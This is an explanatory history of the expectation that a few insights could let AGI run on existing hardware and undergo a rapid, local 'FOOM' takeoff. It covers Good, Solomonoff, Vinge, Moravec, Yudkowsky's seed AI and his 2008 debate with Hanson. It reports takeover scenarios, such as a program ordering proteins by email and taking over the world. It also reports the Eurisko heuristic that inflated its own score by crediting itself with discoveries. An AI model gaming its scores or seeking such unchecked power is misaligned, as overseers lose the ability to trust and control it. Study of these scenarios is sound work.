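# The expectation that a key insight would bring sudden AGI on existing hardware

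## What the view claims and the terms it uses

Many early writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) thought that human-level AI was held back more by a lack of understanding than by a lack of hardware. They expected that once someone found a few missing general ideas about how intelligence works, a program using them would run on ordinary computers. The program would soon start to improve itself, and within weeks or even hours it would go from unremarkable software to something far more intelligent than any person.

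Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave this expectation its best-known form. He considered Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, its strongest critic. The two debated it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and on stage at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both rounds.

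In the Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky described the scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". A programming team, much like the small groups then trying to build general AI, has some new deep insights. It combines them with other researchers' published work and, after a while in its basement, produces a program smart enough to reprogram itself. Later in the debate, Yudkowsky added that the program takes in what it needs from the internet, works out how proteins fold, and emails a DNA sequence to one of the laboratories that ship back finished proteins in 72 hours. Hanson, who retold the story to attack it, emphasized how ordinary the equipment was. In his version, one man has a computer not much better than anybody else's, and some advantage in the program's design lets it take over the world within a few weeks.

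By the mid-2020s, few specialists still expected a key insight to bring sudden AGI on existing hardware. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who holds most of this view, wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that his colleagues tend to rate the scenario as anything from extraordinarily unlikely to already falsified. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which part of the scenario they mean.

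### The stages of the story

The program in the basement is, or soon becomes, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. People set the threshold for AGI at very different levels. In *GPT-4*, Matuschak (2023) called OpenAI's language model of that name a weak and amnesiac AGI because it could match a well-educated teenager on nearly any short task. Byrnes requires a system that could found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help, and in 2025 he saw nothing close. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every domain.

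Writers on the subject call the transition from AGI to superintelligence a takeoff. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. A hard takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, and is nicknamed "FOOM" after the sound of something going up in a rush. Yudkowsky first defined "fast" as weeks or hours, but later in the 2008 exchange he said his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. He also expected some years of ordinary work before the program reached the point where the rise begins, so a long uneventful period of AI research is not evidence against his claim, which is about what happens afterward.

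Yudkowsky attributed the rise to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the design of its own thinking and so becomes better at making the next improvement. He illustrated it with a program ordered to write a better method than X for storing and retrieving memories. The program stores its own memories by method X, so if it finds a better method, it can install that method in itself and start its next job with a better memory. He held that nothing in human history quite compares, because science and farming gave people more knowledge and more time to think but didn't change the circuitry of their brains.

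### Four claims

The basement story consists of four claims: few insights remain to be found, AGI needs little hardware, ability then rises abruptly, and the rise is local. The claims support one another, which is partly why people accept or reject them together. If AGI needs little hardware, a small team can build it. If enough computers for it already exist (a hardware overhang), nobody has to wait for factories to make more, and an abrupt rise becomes easier to believe. But each claim could be true while the others are false, and different evidence bears on each.

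An insight, in this debate, is a general idea about how intelligence works that yields a large gain once somebody understands it. Yudkowsky compared it to calculus, which made many physics problems easier to solve. At Jane Street he guessed that the field needed about ten more insights to reach AGI, each as big as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical account of causality. He said the number was certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred, but admitted that this was an intuitive judgement and hard to quantify. Hanson pictured thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use things.

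The numbers reflect a disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky about what makes a mind powerful. They used "architecture" to mean a mind's general design, and "content" to mean the facts, skills, routines and strategies it has accumulated. If power comes mostly from architecture, a program with the right design and an internet connection can quickly acquire content, but if it comes mostly from content, a well-designed but nearly empty program stays far behind a civilisation that has been accumulating content for thousands of years. The boundary between the two is not clear-cut. Hanson readily granted that a box the size of a brain could be vastly more powerful than a brain, but said he would call most of the difference content where Yudkowsky might call it architecture.

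The claim that few insights are missing gains support if one compact design learns many unrelated kinds of work with little further invention, and loses support if progress comes from many small refinements of similar importance. A simple design that became capable only after learning from an enormous amount of human writing would not fully fit either man's view, because the design would be as short as Yudkowsky expected but the content would be as indispensable as Hanson said.

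The hardware claim is that a machine within reach of a small team, in some versions a single home computer, has enough computing power for AGI. Yudkowsky held this view, and according to the Foresight Institute, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky also kept insisting that existing machines had enough processing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec, by contrast, wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI performance tended to improve at the rate researchers got faster machines. He predicted that cheap computers would reach the power of a brain in the 2020s.

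The claim about hardware becomes more plausible if small computers keep matching what once required large ones, with no sign of a lower limit. Evidence against it would be that ability continues to depend on the size of the computer, and that systems lose ability when engineers shrink them. This second kind of evidence is harder to interpret than it looks, because laboratories that own large computers will use them even if a better program could manage with less.

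Yudkowsky himself listed outcomes that should not happen if he was right about the abrupt rise. In one, a crude self-modifying program climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. In another, programmers bring a mostly non-self-modifying program to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then a little beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly. He allowed that researchers might gradually bring a system to average human ability, but he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. A leap in general ability over weeks that no matching increase in money, chips or staff could explain would be evidence in his favour. A leap on a single test would not be enough, because the claim is about general ability.

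A rise is local if one project pulls ahead of the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky noted that most critics attacked the speed in his scenario, while Hanson attacked the locality. Hanson thought it quite likely that intelligent machines would make the economy grow much faster than it does now, but he expected the whole world economy to grow together as its members traded improvements. Yudkowsky's list of things he expected not to happen included his best guess at Hanson's picture. In it, a large and varied population of specialised AIs, none of them better than a person all round, buy and sell knowledge and skills and grow together like an economy with a shorter doubling time. Several developers staying within months of one another and copying each other's methods would be evidence for Hanson's side, while a single developer whose lead widens and whose results rivals cannot reproduce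 would be evidence for Yudkowsky's.

People can accept some of the four and reject others. A researcher could believe that ten ideas are enough but that using them requires a warehouse full of chips. Hanson accepted that the pace of growth might change sharply but rejected the idea of a lone winner. Byrnes expects an abrupt and local rise, but he doesn't think it requires recursive self-improvement, because he thinks very little research separates the first impressive system of the right kind from superintelligence. Proof that AIs are poor at improving themselves would therefore weaken Yudkowsky's version but leave Byrnes's mostly intact. A local rise also doesn't have to be especially quick. When Hanson pointed out that a two-year takeoff, if visible after one year, might give the world a year to destroy the AI, Yudkowsky answered that projects have kept secrets for two years before.

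### What "runs on a desktop" can mean

Compute is computing work, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, which the computer holds in a form like scientific notation. A total in FLOP measures how much work a task takes, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine can do it. A machine also needs enough memory, and has to move numbers in and out of it quickly enough to keep the processor busy, but FLOP and FLOP/s don't measure either of these.

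Training produces a model from data or experience, and inference is running the finished model. Training can take vastly more computation because it involves running the model a great many times. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about five million games, according to Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. Suppose a desktop computer is fast enough for inference, but only just, so that the finished program plays one game in an hour. Playing the five million training games one after another would take that computer five million hours, or about 570 years, not counting the computation needed to adjust the program based on those games.

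The statement that AGI "runs on a desktop" may be true of inference and false of training. If only inference fits on a desktop, a large company still has to make the program in its data centre, but copies could then spread anywhere. The basement story requires training to fit too, since the team has to produce the program on computers it already owns. Byrnes guesses that something like one gaming graphics card will be enough both to train a human-level AGI from scratch and to run it at human speed.

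Three reference points give these claims a scale. One is a home computer of the mid-1990s. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes a remark by Yudkowsky that human ingenuity might eventually get AGI to run on such a machine. A typical processor of that time ran at roughly 100 million cycles per second and completed at most about one floating-point operation per cycle, so a rough estimate of its maximum speed is 10^8 FLOP/s. Real programs ran slower. Grace (2015) quotes Moravec as putting the home computer of 2009 at about 10,000 million (10^10) instructions per second. Instructions and FLOP are different units, but the two figures are consistent with the growth in computer speed over those years.

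A modern gaming graphics card is about a million times faster than the mid-1990s machine. These cards draw game scenes by doing many small calculations at once, and AI programs consist largely of such calculations. NVIDIA reports a peak of 104.8 trillion operations per second at ordinary precision, or about 10^14 FLOP/s, for its GeForce RTX 5090, from the generation it introduced in 2025. At the lowest precision the chip supports, which is enough for some AI programs, the peak is sixteen times higher. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090* lists the card at $1,999.

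Nobody can measure the human brain's speed in the same way. Joe Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts for Open Philanthropy, relied most on an estimate of how many signals pass between brain cells. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and a neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 below one in ten. Moravec's later estimate was lower, at about 10^14, while Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose figures Grace reports, estimated 10^18 for simulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons.

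| Machine | Approximate speed (FLOP/s) | Multiple of a mid-1990s desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s desktop | 10^8 | 1 |
| Gaming graphics card (RTX 5090) | 10^14 | 1 million |
| Human brain, usual range | 10^13 to 10^17 | 100,000 to 1 billion |

These brain figures are amounts of computing power that would probably be enough, and the true minimum may be lower. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough, though a better engineer might need fewer. The table still shows a large difference between two versions of the hardware claim that people often treat as one. The graphics card falls inside the range for the brain, so human-level AI on a single card would require software about as efficient as the brain's own methods, or some ten times more efficient if Carlsmith's central figure is right. The mid-1990s desktop falls short of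 even the bottom of the range by a factor of 100,000, and more efficient software would have to make up the whole difference.

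## Origins of the expectation, from Good to seed AI (1965 to 2007)

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the best-known early argument that a machine could set off its own rapid improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would then never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

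By definition, a machine that beats everybody at all intellectual work also beats everybody at designing machines. But Good also had to assume that people can build such a machine. His support for this was a guess that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. The explosion also requires each machine to build a better one without the gains shrinking or the work slowing down, and Good didn't argue for that. J. S. Hall pointed out this gap in *Self-Improving AI* (2007). Even if people can build a mind equal to their own, and that mind can build another, it doesn't follow that either can improve itself without limit.

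The machine Good had in mind was nothing like a home computer. He expected a very large artificial neural network with millions of units working at once, and a multimillion-dollar installation for looking up information. He estimated that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and he doubted that anyone would put up more than about £100 million. He allowed that reliable electronic parts might need less parallelism than the brain's unreliable neurons. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. Good didn't say how fast the explosion would be, and one lasting decades would fit everything he wrote, so his paper supports at most the basement story's claim of an abrupt rise, and only loosely.

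### How fast the explosion might be

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning from data, put numbers on the rise. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he supposed that machines as capable as human computer scientists already exist and that a fixed yearly budget buys more of them. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending. Then:

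dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In words, the community grows by the amount of money spent times what each dollar buys, and computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers to improve it. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. Combining the equations gives:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Growth that depends on the square of the size reaches infinity in a finite time. With R = 1, which is enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price, it gets there in about four and a half years. With R = 0.1 it takes about 11 years, and with R = 0.01 a little over 21.

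Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, because they assume that computing keeps getting cheaper. But he thought a hundredfold increase within the 11 years was very likely. That increase would be spread over about a decade and rely on a budget of ten million dollars a year and a steady supply of better chips, so it doesn't support the idea of a takeoff within weeks on existing computers. Solomonoff was, however, close to Yudkowsky's later position on what was holding AI back. He wrote that the worst bottleneck was the lack of a general theory of problem solving. He thought finding one would take between 1 and 50 years, most likely 2 to 25, and that human-level machines would follow within perhaps a decade or so.

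Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected a much faster change. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he compared the arrival of superhuman machines to the rise of humankind. He argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads instead of in the world. Machines that ran such trials faster still would bring another change of the same kind, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Vinge wondered what the world would look like a month or two afterwards, or a day or two, and said he had only analogies to go on, whereas Solomonoff had based his estimate of a decade on stated assumptions that others could check.

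Vinge also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he based these years largely on the trend in computer hardware. But he thought the software would be tricky, with many false starts, and would probably arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. In that case, there would be a hardware overhang when the first program reached human level. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg later analysed this situation formally.

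### Dating AI by the power of the brain

Many of Vinge's contemporaries thought the hardware trend was enough to predict when AI would arrive. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, most participants accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it, while others suspected that single neurons compute so much that machines might be ten billion times too weak.

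Moravec based his later figure on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and detects edges and movements at every point. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to do the same for one point, so matching the retina would take 1 billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by that ratio to get 10^14 instructions per second. He checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which examined moves at a rate that would have taken a general-purpose computer 3 × 10^12 instructions per second.

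The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that computing power grows exponentially and that the rate of growth is increasing. According to LessWrong, he puts the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world, in 2045. He expected a gradual approach, and Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* listed him under soft takeoffs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), also started from the brain's processing power and the date when computers would match it. He added that the software might come from programs that learn by methods like the brain's, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

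These forecasts work if hardware limits AI progress, and the trend Moravec had found in AI performance was some evidence that it does. But if progress depends on a missing idea, the curve gives only the date when computers match the brain's computing power. The idea might come twenty years before that date and work on weaker machines, or it might come fifty years after.

Yudkowsky thought the ideas could come early. In *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, a 1998 post to a mailing list for the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, he wrote that with a Manhattan Project behind him and computing power equal to one brain, he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years. With much less power, it would take about ten years and a substantial fraction of the internet of the day. The Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He claimed that humanity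 already had what it needed, even if no other field invented anything more. The reason he gave was his confidence that he could do it. That is a weaker basis than Moravec's trend, which anyone could check against the next decade of chips, because nobody had a comparable way to measure how close Yudkowsky was.

### From faster chips to seed AI

Yudkowsky's first essay on the subject had also started from a hardware curve. He announced *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996, when he was a teenager, and advised getting to the Singularity as fast as possible. The opening, as Laurel Papworth quoted it on a blog in 2005, supposes that computing speed doubles every two years and that AIs then take over the research. Because the AIs run on the faster computers, each doubling halves the time to the next one. The doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, then three months,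 and the infinite series adds up to four years. Yudkowsky counted from the expected date of human-level hardware and arrived at 2021.

Yudkowsky used the same sum against Hanson that month. Hanson had objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that even smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that AIs could outrun this difficulty without getting smarter, just by speeding up their own chips. He later stopped defending this scenario. In the 1998 post he said it illustrated positive feedback but was not plausible as it stood, because nothing guaranteed that the doublings would continue. In 2001 he called it "a metaphor, not a projection".

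By then Yudkowsky had an argument that didn't depend on better chips. The philosopher Max More had accepted that human-level AI was coming but doubted that it would quickly become superintelligent. In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Yudkowsky answered that an AI's intelligence depends on both its computer's raw power and how efficiently it uses that power, and that a more intelligent AI can rewrite its own code to be more efficient. If the first version were so inefficient that it needed a hundred times the power of a brain to think at all, and it then became good enough at programming to match the brain's efficiency, its old abilities would occupy only 1% of the computer, leaving 99% free for new ones. He expected a long wait while the AI struggled to understand its own architecture, followed by a "sharp snap upwards" that would begin below human level and quickly pass it.

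In the same post, Yudkowsky also considered the opposite case, in which human programmers were more efficient than evolution. The AI might then reach human ability on a tenth of a brain's computing power, and it would have no slack to use up. He thought it could stay at human level through two or three further doublings of computer power, though for no more than ten years. In this version of the argument, the claim about hardware and the claim about an abrupt rise are in tension, because the leap is largest when the first AI is wasteful and runs on an enormous computer. An efficient AI would need another source of computing power, such as other people's machines, to make the same leap.

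In a reply to a reader in November 1999, Yudkowsky said he had invented the term "seed AI" for a program that starts out much less intelligent than a person but understands its own source code. He wrote that month that such a program recursively improves itself until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes able to invent nanotechnology.

He was far from sure that it would fit on small computers. In *Is an SI possible with todays hardware?* (1999), he estimated that a single supercomputer could run a seed AI in 2020 at the earliest, and a cluster of ordinary computers could do so in 2010. If somebody could make much of the internet work as one machine, a seed AI could run on it immediately, "if we had the software". A few months later, in *Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999), he listed massive hardware among his requirements for building one. The 1998 post on human-level AI allows that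 a vastly superhuman mind might write a suitable program for a Mac Plus, a desktop computer from 1986, but calls it improbable that any human or seed AI could. The stronger claim that people themselves might get AGI onto an old home computer isn't in these early texts.

### The Singularity Institute's plan

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) described how to build a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He chose these years as a deadline, rather than from a chart of computer speeds, because he feared that nanotechnology would wipe out humanity if AI didn't come first. Under the plan, volunteers would write a new programming language and an AI system to help ordinary programmers. Companies would build an industry around these tools, and the resulting improvements would go into a seed AI named Elisson.

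He expected this to take a lot of invention. Creating a mind wasn't "a matter of a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", he wrote, and a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. Both statements are hard to reconcile with his later claim, which he defended against Hanson, that few insights remain. But the plan and the later view both place the difficulty in the design. He thought the computers in the institute's basement might be enough, or the institute might have to rent a supercomputer for a few days for a couple of million dollars. If neither was powerful enough, the researchers would keep working and try again when someone built a better machine.

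He had fewer doubts about the speed. He expected AI to go quickly from well below human ability to well above it, because an AI near human level would be able to improve its own design. He called a merely human-level AI a low-probability outcome. He thought the AI would then develop nanotechnology with a few pieces of laboratory equipment, within a couple of days or a couple of weeks at most.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a note he then added to the plan, Yudkowsky dropped the open-source volunteers and said that creating an AI industry might be unnecessary. He now wanted a private team to build the seed AI in three stages, because a better understanding of the problem might reduce the resources needed. *Milestones for GISAI*, a 2001 post about the institute's design, sets out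 such stages. The AI first works toward general intelligence while modifying itself unintelligently. It then uses that intelligence to understand and change its own design. Finally it brings its skills up to human level, or gets more hardware, and continues from there. The post defines a hard takeoff as a rise in intelligence that needs no significant further human help and continues until the AI is well past human intelligence. The definition didn't yet include a time limit, such as days or weeks.

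The plan made sense only if a small charity could come up with the ideas AGI needed and afford the hardware. Yudkowsky expected the institute to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people, and he thought that with unlimited time this would probably be enough. If AGI required thousands of separate inventions, two dozen people could make only a tiny share of them and would have to wait for others to make the rest. If it required years of computing on the world's largest machines, the institute couldn't have paid for it. As late as November 1998, Yudkowsky had accepted a price of around a billion dollars at the low end, a figure he called purely intuitive. Computers got cheaper over the next two years, but not nearly enough for a small charity to afford such a project. Mostly, Yudkowsky had changed his mind about how much work the design would take.

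Peter Voss also thought a small group could build general AI, and his company, Adaptive AI, was trying to do so. In a chapter describing his design, Voss (2002) held that general intelligence consists of a limited number of closely connected components and that existing hardware and software were good enough "given the right design". This is closer to the basement story than anything in Yudkowsky's 1999 plan.

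### Eurisko

The plan describes Eurisko as the best example so far of a seed AI, "or, for that matter, of any AI". The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko at Stanford around 1980, after writing a program called AM that explored mathematics. AM began with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly to do with sets, and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. It rediscovered the counting numbers and then the primes, but after a while it found less and less of interest. Lenat thought this was because heuristics suited to sets weren't much use for the newer concepts, and AM couldn't change its heuristics.

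Eurisko could change its heuristics. It stored each one as a record with many fields, such as the conditions under which the heuristic applied, what it did, how often it had worked and how much it was worth. Other heuristics could read and edit those fields, just as they edited circuit designs. If a heuristic usually failed but occasionally did very well, another could write narrower versions of it, and Eurisko would try these out and adjust their worth based on the results. The heuristics that did the editing had records too, so they could edit each other. One such change, which Yudkowsky liked to cite, turned advice to investigate extreme cases into advice to investigate cases close to the extremes.

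Lenat's most famous success with Eurisko was in a space war game called *Traveller*. Players in its national tournament designed fleets under a long, complicated rulebook, with a budget of a trillion credits. Eurisko's fleet of numerous slow, heavily armed ships won in 1981, and Eurisko won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. It also came up with new three-dimensional layouts for parts of computer chips. Lenat contributed a lot to these results. He reviewed the overnight runs, threw out bad ideas and encouraged promising ones. In his 1983 paper on Eurisko, he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the *Traveller* win and the program 40%.

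Eurisko did much worse at improving itself. Solomonoff reported in 1985 that Lenat had not gotten it to devise good heuristics for itself, although Lenat remained optimistic. Some of the changes were worthless. One heuristic gained a very high score by finding valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of their discoverers. Lenat and John Seely Brown offered a partial explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983). AM's mathematical concepts were short Lisp programs, and Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small random change to one often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics were longer and more complex, and a small change usually broke them. Dividing each heuristic into fields helped, but the people who chose the fields had done much of the thinking. Lenat came to believe that the program lacked knowledge, and moved on to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense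 knowledge into a computer by hand.

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson, writing in the plan that an AI's ability to work on itself was necessary for takeoff but not enough, and that it also needed "a fundamental spark of creativity". He worried that if thousands of AIs shared their improvements over the internet, they would find all the easy gains in the first two days and then nothing interesting would happen. Judged by the stages in the institute's 2001 design, Eurisko never got beyond unintelligent self-modification. That is a reasonable explanation of why it stalled, but it leaves the seed AI proposal without a working example. Eurisko was evidence that a program can usefully edit some of its own rules on the computers of 1980, but not that the edits can build on one another for long, which a takeoff needs.

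### Yudkowsky's view on the eve of the debate

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 for a collection published in 2007, describes general intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of interdependent specialised processes, arranged on five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He was still far from claiming that a few ideas would be enough to create it. He also argued that an AI would have advantages over evolved minds, above all in improving itself. He later declared on his website that everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier was completely obsolete, and said he would work on a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself precisely while keeping its goals. The institute changed direction too. The plan of 1999 had been to cause an intelligence explosion as soon as possible, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks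 from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from one.

The danger is also the main subject of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Yudkowsky judged sharp jumps in intelligence more likely than a gradual climb, and pointed out that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He complained that people outside the field talk about faster hardware as if it were progress in AI, but he no longer treated hardware as irrelevant. He argued that researchers with enough computing power can use brute force in place of understanding, so each generation of chips reduces the insight needed to build an AI without helping to make it safe. On this account, the number of missing ideas depends on how much computing power people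 have when they look for them.

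## Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for a sudden rise on ordinary computers

Hanson opened the 2008 debate by imagining a company, UberTool Corp, that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It asks a venture capitalist for millions to put them through repeated rounds of improvement. It plans to keep the main results to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but he thought these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

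The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of rapidly improving tools, and he then led a skilled team for years to build them. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anybody what computers could do for the people who build them. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically productive even at improving the tools. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small group of AIs, or a single AI, to take over the world by a method that had done so little for Engelbart.

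Yudkowsky immediately replied that UberTool would need an innovation at least as large as the appearance of human brains, and that farming was too low a standard. Over the next three weeks he wrote a series of posts explaining why he thought a self-improving AI would qualify.

### Cascades, cycles and insight

In the posts, Yudkowsky treated evolution, human invention and AI as forms of optimisation, by which he meant searching a huge space of possible designs for the few that serve some purpose. The speed of a search depends on how many good improvements lie close to the current design. It also depends on the resources available, such as computing power or the number of animals in a population, and on how efficiently the search uses them. Yudkowsky then listed ways such a search could speed up abruptly.

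In a cascade, one development makes different ones possible. Farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debt, and so to writing. It also produced enough spare food to support cities and full-time specialists. None of this required human brains to improve. From a distance, a cascade can look like a break in history even if people were searching at a steady pace. Yudkowsky admitted that it seems very difficult to predict which developments will cascade.

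A cycle repeats the same step, using each round's output as the next round's input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies away if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi calculated that the factor would reach 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers. With layer 57 in place, the team pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. The radiation rose and levelled off after each pull, until pulling the rod out another twelve inches brought the factor to 1.0006 and the radiation kept climbing, doubling every two minutes. At 0.9994 the reaction would have died away, and someone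 who had watched only the first 56 layers would have had no reason to expect a different result from layer 57.

Yudkowsky knew that software doesn't improve this regularly, because a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code over and over. But he thought it made sense to ask how many further improvements each improvement leads to on average, and whether that number is above or below 1.

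Yudkowsky illustrated insight with a parable about creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number. Later they evolve the ability to add six to odd numbers, and eventually they have so many special cases that they gain nothing from learning to add in general. Evolution tends to work like this because it makes only small changes to existing designs, whereas a person can grasp addition and have every case at once. An insight can give whoever has it a sudden advantage, but the steps that led to it can't be repeated for further gains. Nobody can repeat Newton's steps to get a calculus twice as powerful, for example. Yudkowsky expected insights to give sudden advantages to AI programmers and later to the AIs themselves.

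### Recursion and the five levels

All these jumps happened while the human brain stayed much the same. Yudkowsky divided the work behind any achievement into five levels to explain what would be different about AI.

| Level | In human history | In a self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which built the brain | The programmers, and later the AI itself |
| Cognitive | The brain's own methods, mostly hidden from its owner | The AI's basic methods of thinking |
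| Metaknowledge | Ways of finding things out, such as science | What it knows about solving programming problems |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | What it knows about chess |
| Object level | Building a bridge | Writing a chess program |

A change near the top has larger effects because it influences everything below it. People have transformed the lower three levels, but Yudkowsky thought the upper two had hardly changed in ten thousand years. An AI that writes itself a better memory is doing an object-level job that changes its own cognitive level, which is work that natural selection did for people. He called this connection from the bottom of the table back to the top "recursion" and considered it the sharpest break with the past.

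A program that edits itself doesn't automatically get this benefit. An optimising compiler translates a program into machine code that does the same thing faster. If it compiles its own code, it becomes faster, but it usually finds the same improvements as before. Yudkowsky also considered a compiler that always runs out of time and so finds a few more improvements whenever it gets faster. If the first round makes it 20% faster and each later gain is a fifth of the one before, its speed rises to 24% above the original, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. Eurisko was more recursive than these compilers, but it also stalled, and Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight.

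Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation of why Engelbart didn't take over the world. Computers helped with the visible parts of intellectual work, such as cutting and pasting text, but the ideas still had to come from the brain's hidden methods. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of a writer's effort went into fighting the typewriter, a gain he expected to be 20% would be only 2%. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky believed that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than one in the 1950s. Yudkowsky replied that productivity gains matter here only if they are used to make better tools, and that most office work isn't used that way. He said things would have been different if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

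Engelbart also relied on other people's progress. If a team makes only 1% of the progress it uses, raising its own productivity by 50% speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%. Yudkowsky invented these figures as an illustration, but the reasoning is sound and applies equally to an AI project that gets its chips, software and ideas from outside. To avoid this limit, the AI would have to do nearly all the relevant research itself. Yudkowsky accepted this, and expected the fastest part of the rise to begin when the AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. His answer to UberTool therefore depends on one program acquiring most of a research community's abilities before its rivals do.

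### The growth equations

Yudkowsky explained the effect of recursion with a savings example. Suppose a bond pays $10 a year and its owner spends the money. The total received after t years is

y = m·t

where m is the yearly payment. The total is $10 after one year and $30 after three. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, income depends on how much has already accumulated:

dy/dt = m·y

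In the equation dy/dt = m·y, the left side is the rate at which y grows. If y starts at 1, the solution is y = e^(m·t), which is continuously compounded interest. More generally, Yudkowsky suggested replacing y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y), so that the rate of progress depends on what the process has already achieved.

Applying this to history, Yudkowsky argued that natural selection, pushing on brains with roughly constant force, had improved them at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. Human brains, which stayed roughly the same, had then increased knowledge exponentially or a little faster. If that knowledge now began to improve the brain itself, he thought progress would "either flatline or blow up". A gradual takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole". He didn't think anyone could really solve such equations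 to describe a self-improving AI, and he offered them only to show why past trends might not continue.

An illustration that isn't Yudkowsky's helps to test how narrow the keyhole is. Let I be a machine's intelligence, starting at 1, and suppose that

dI/dt = I^k

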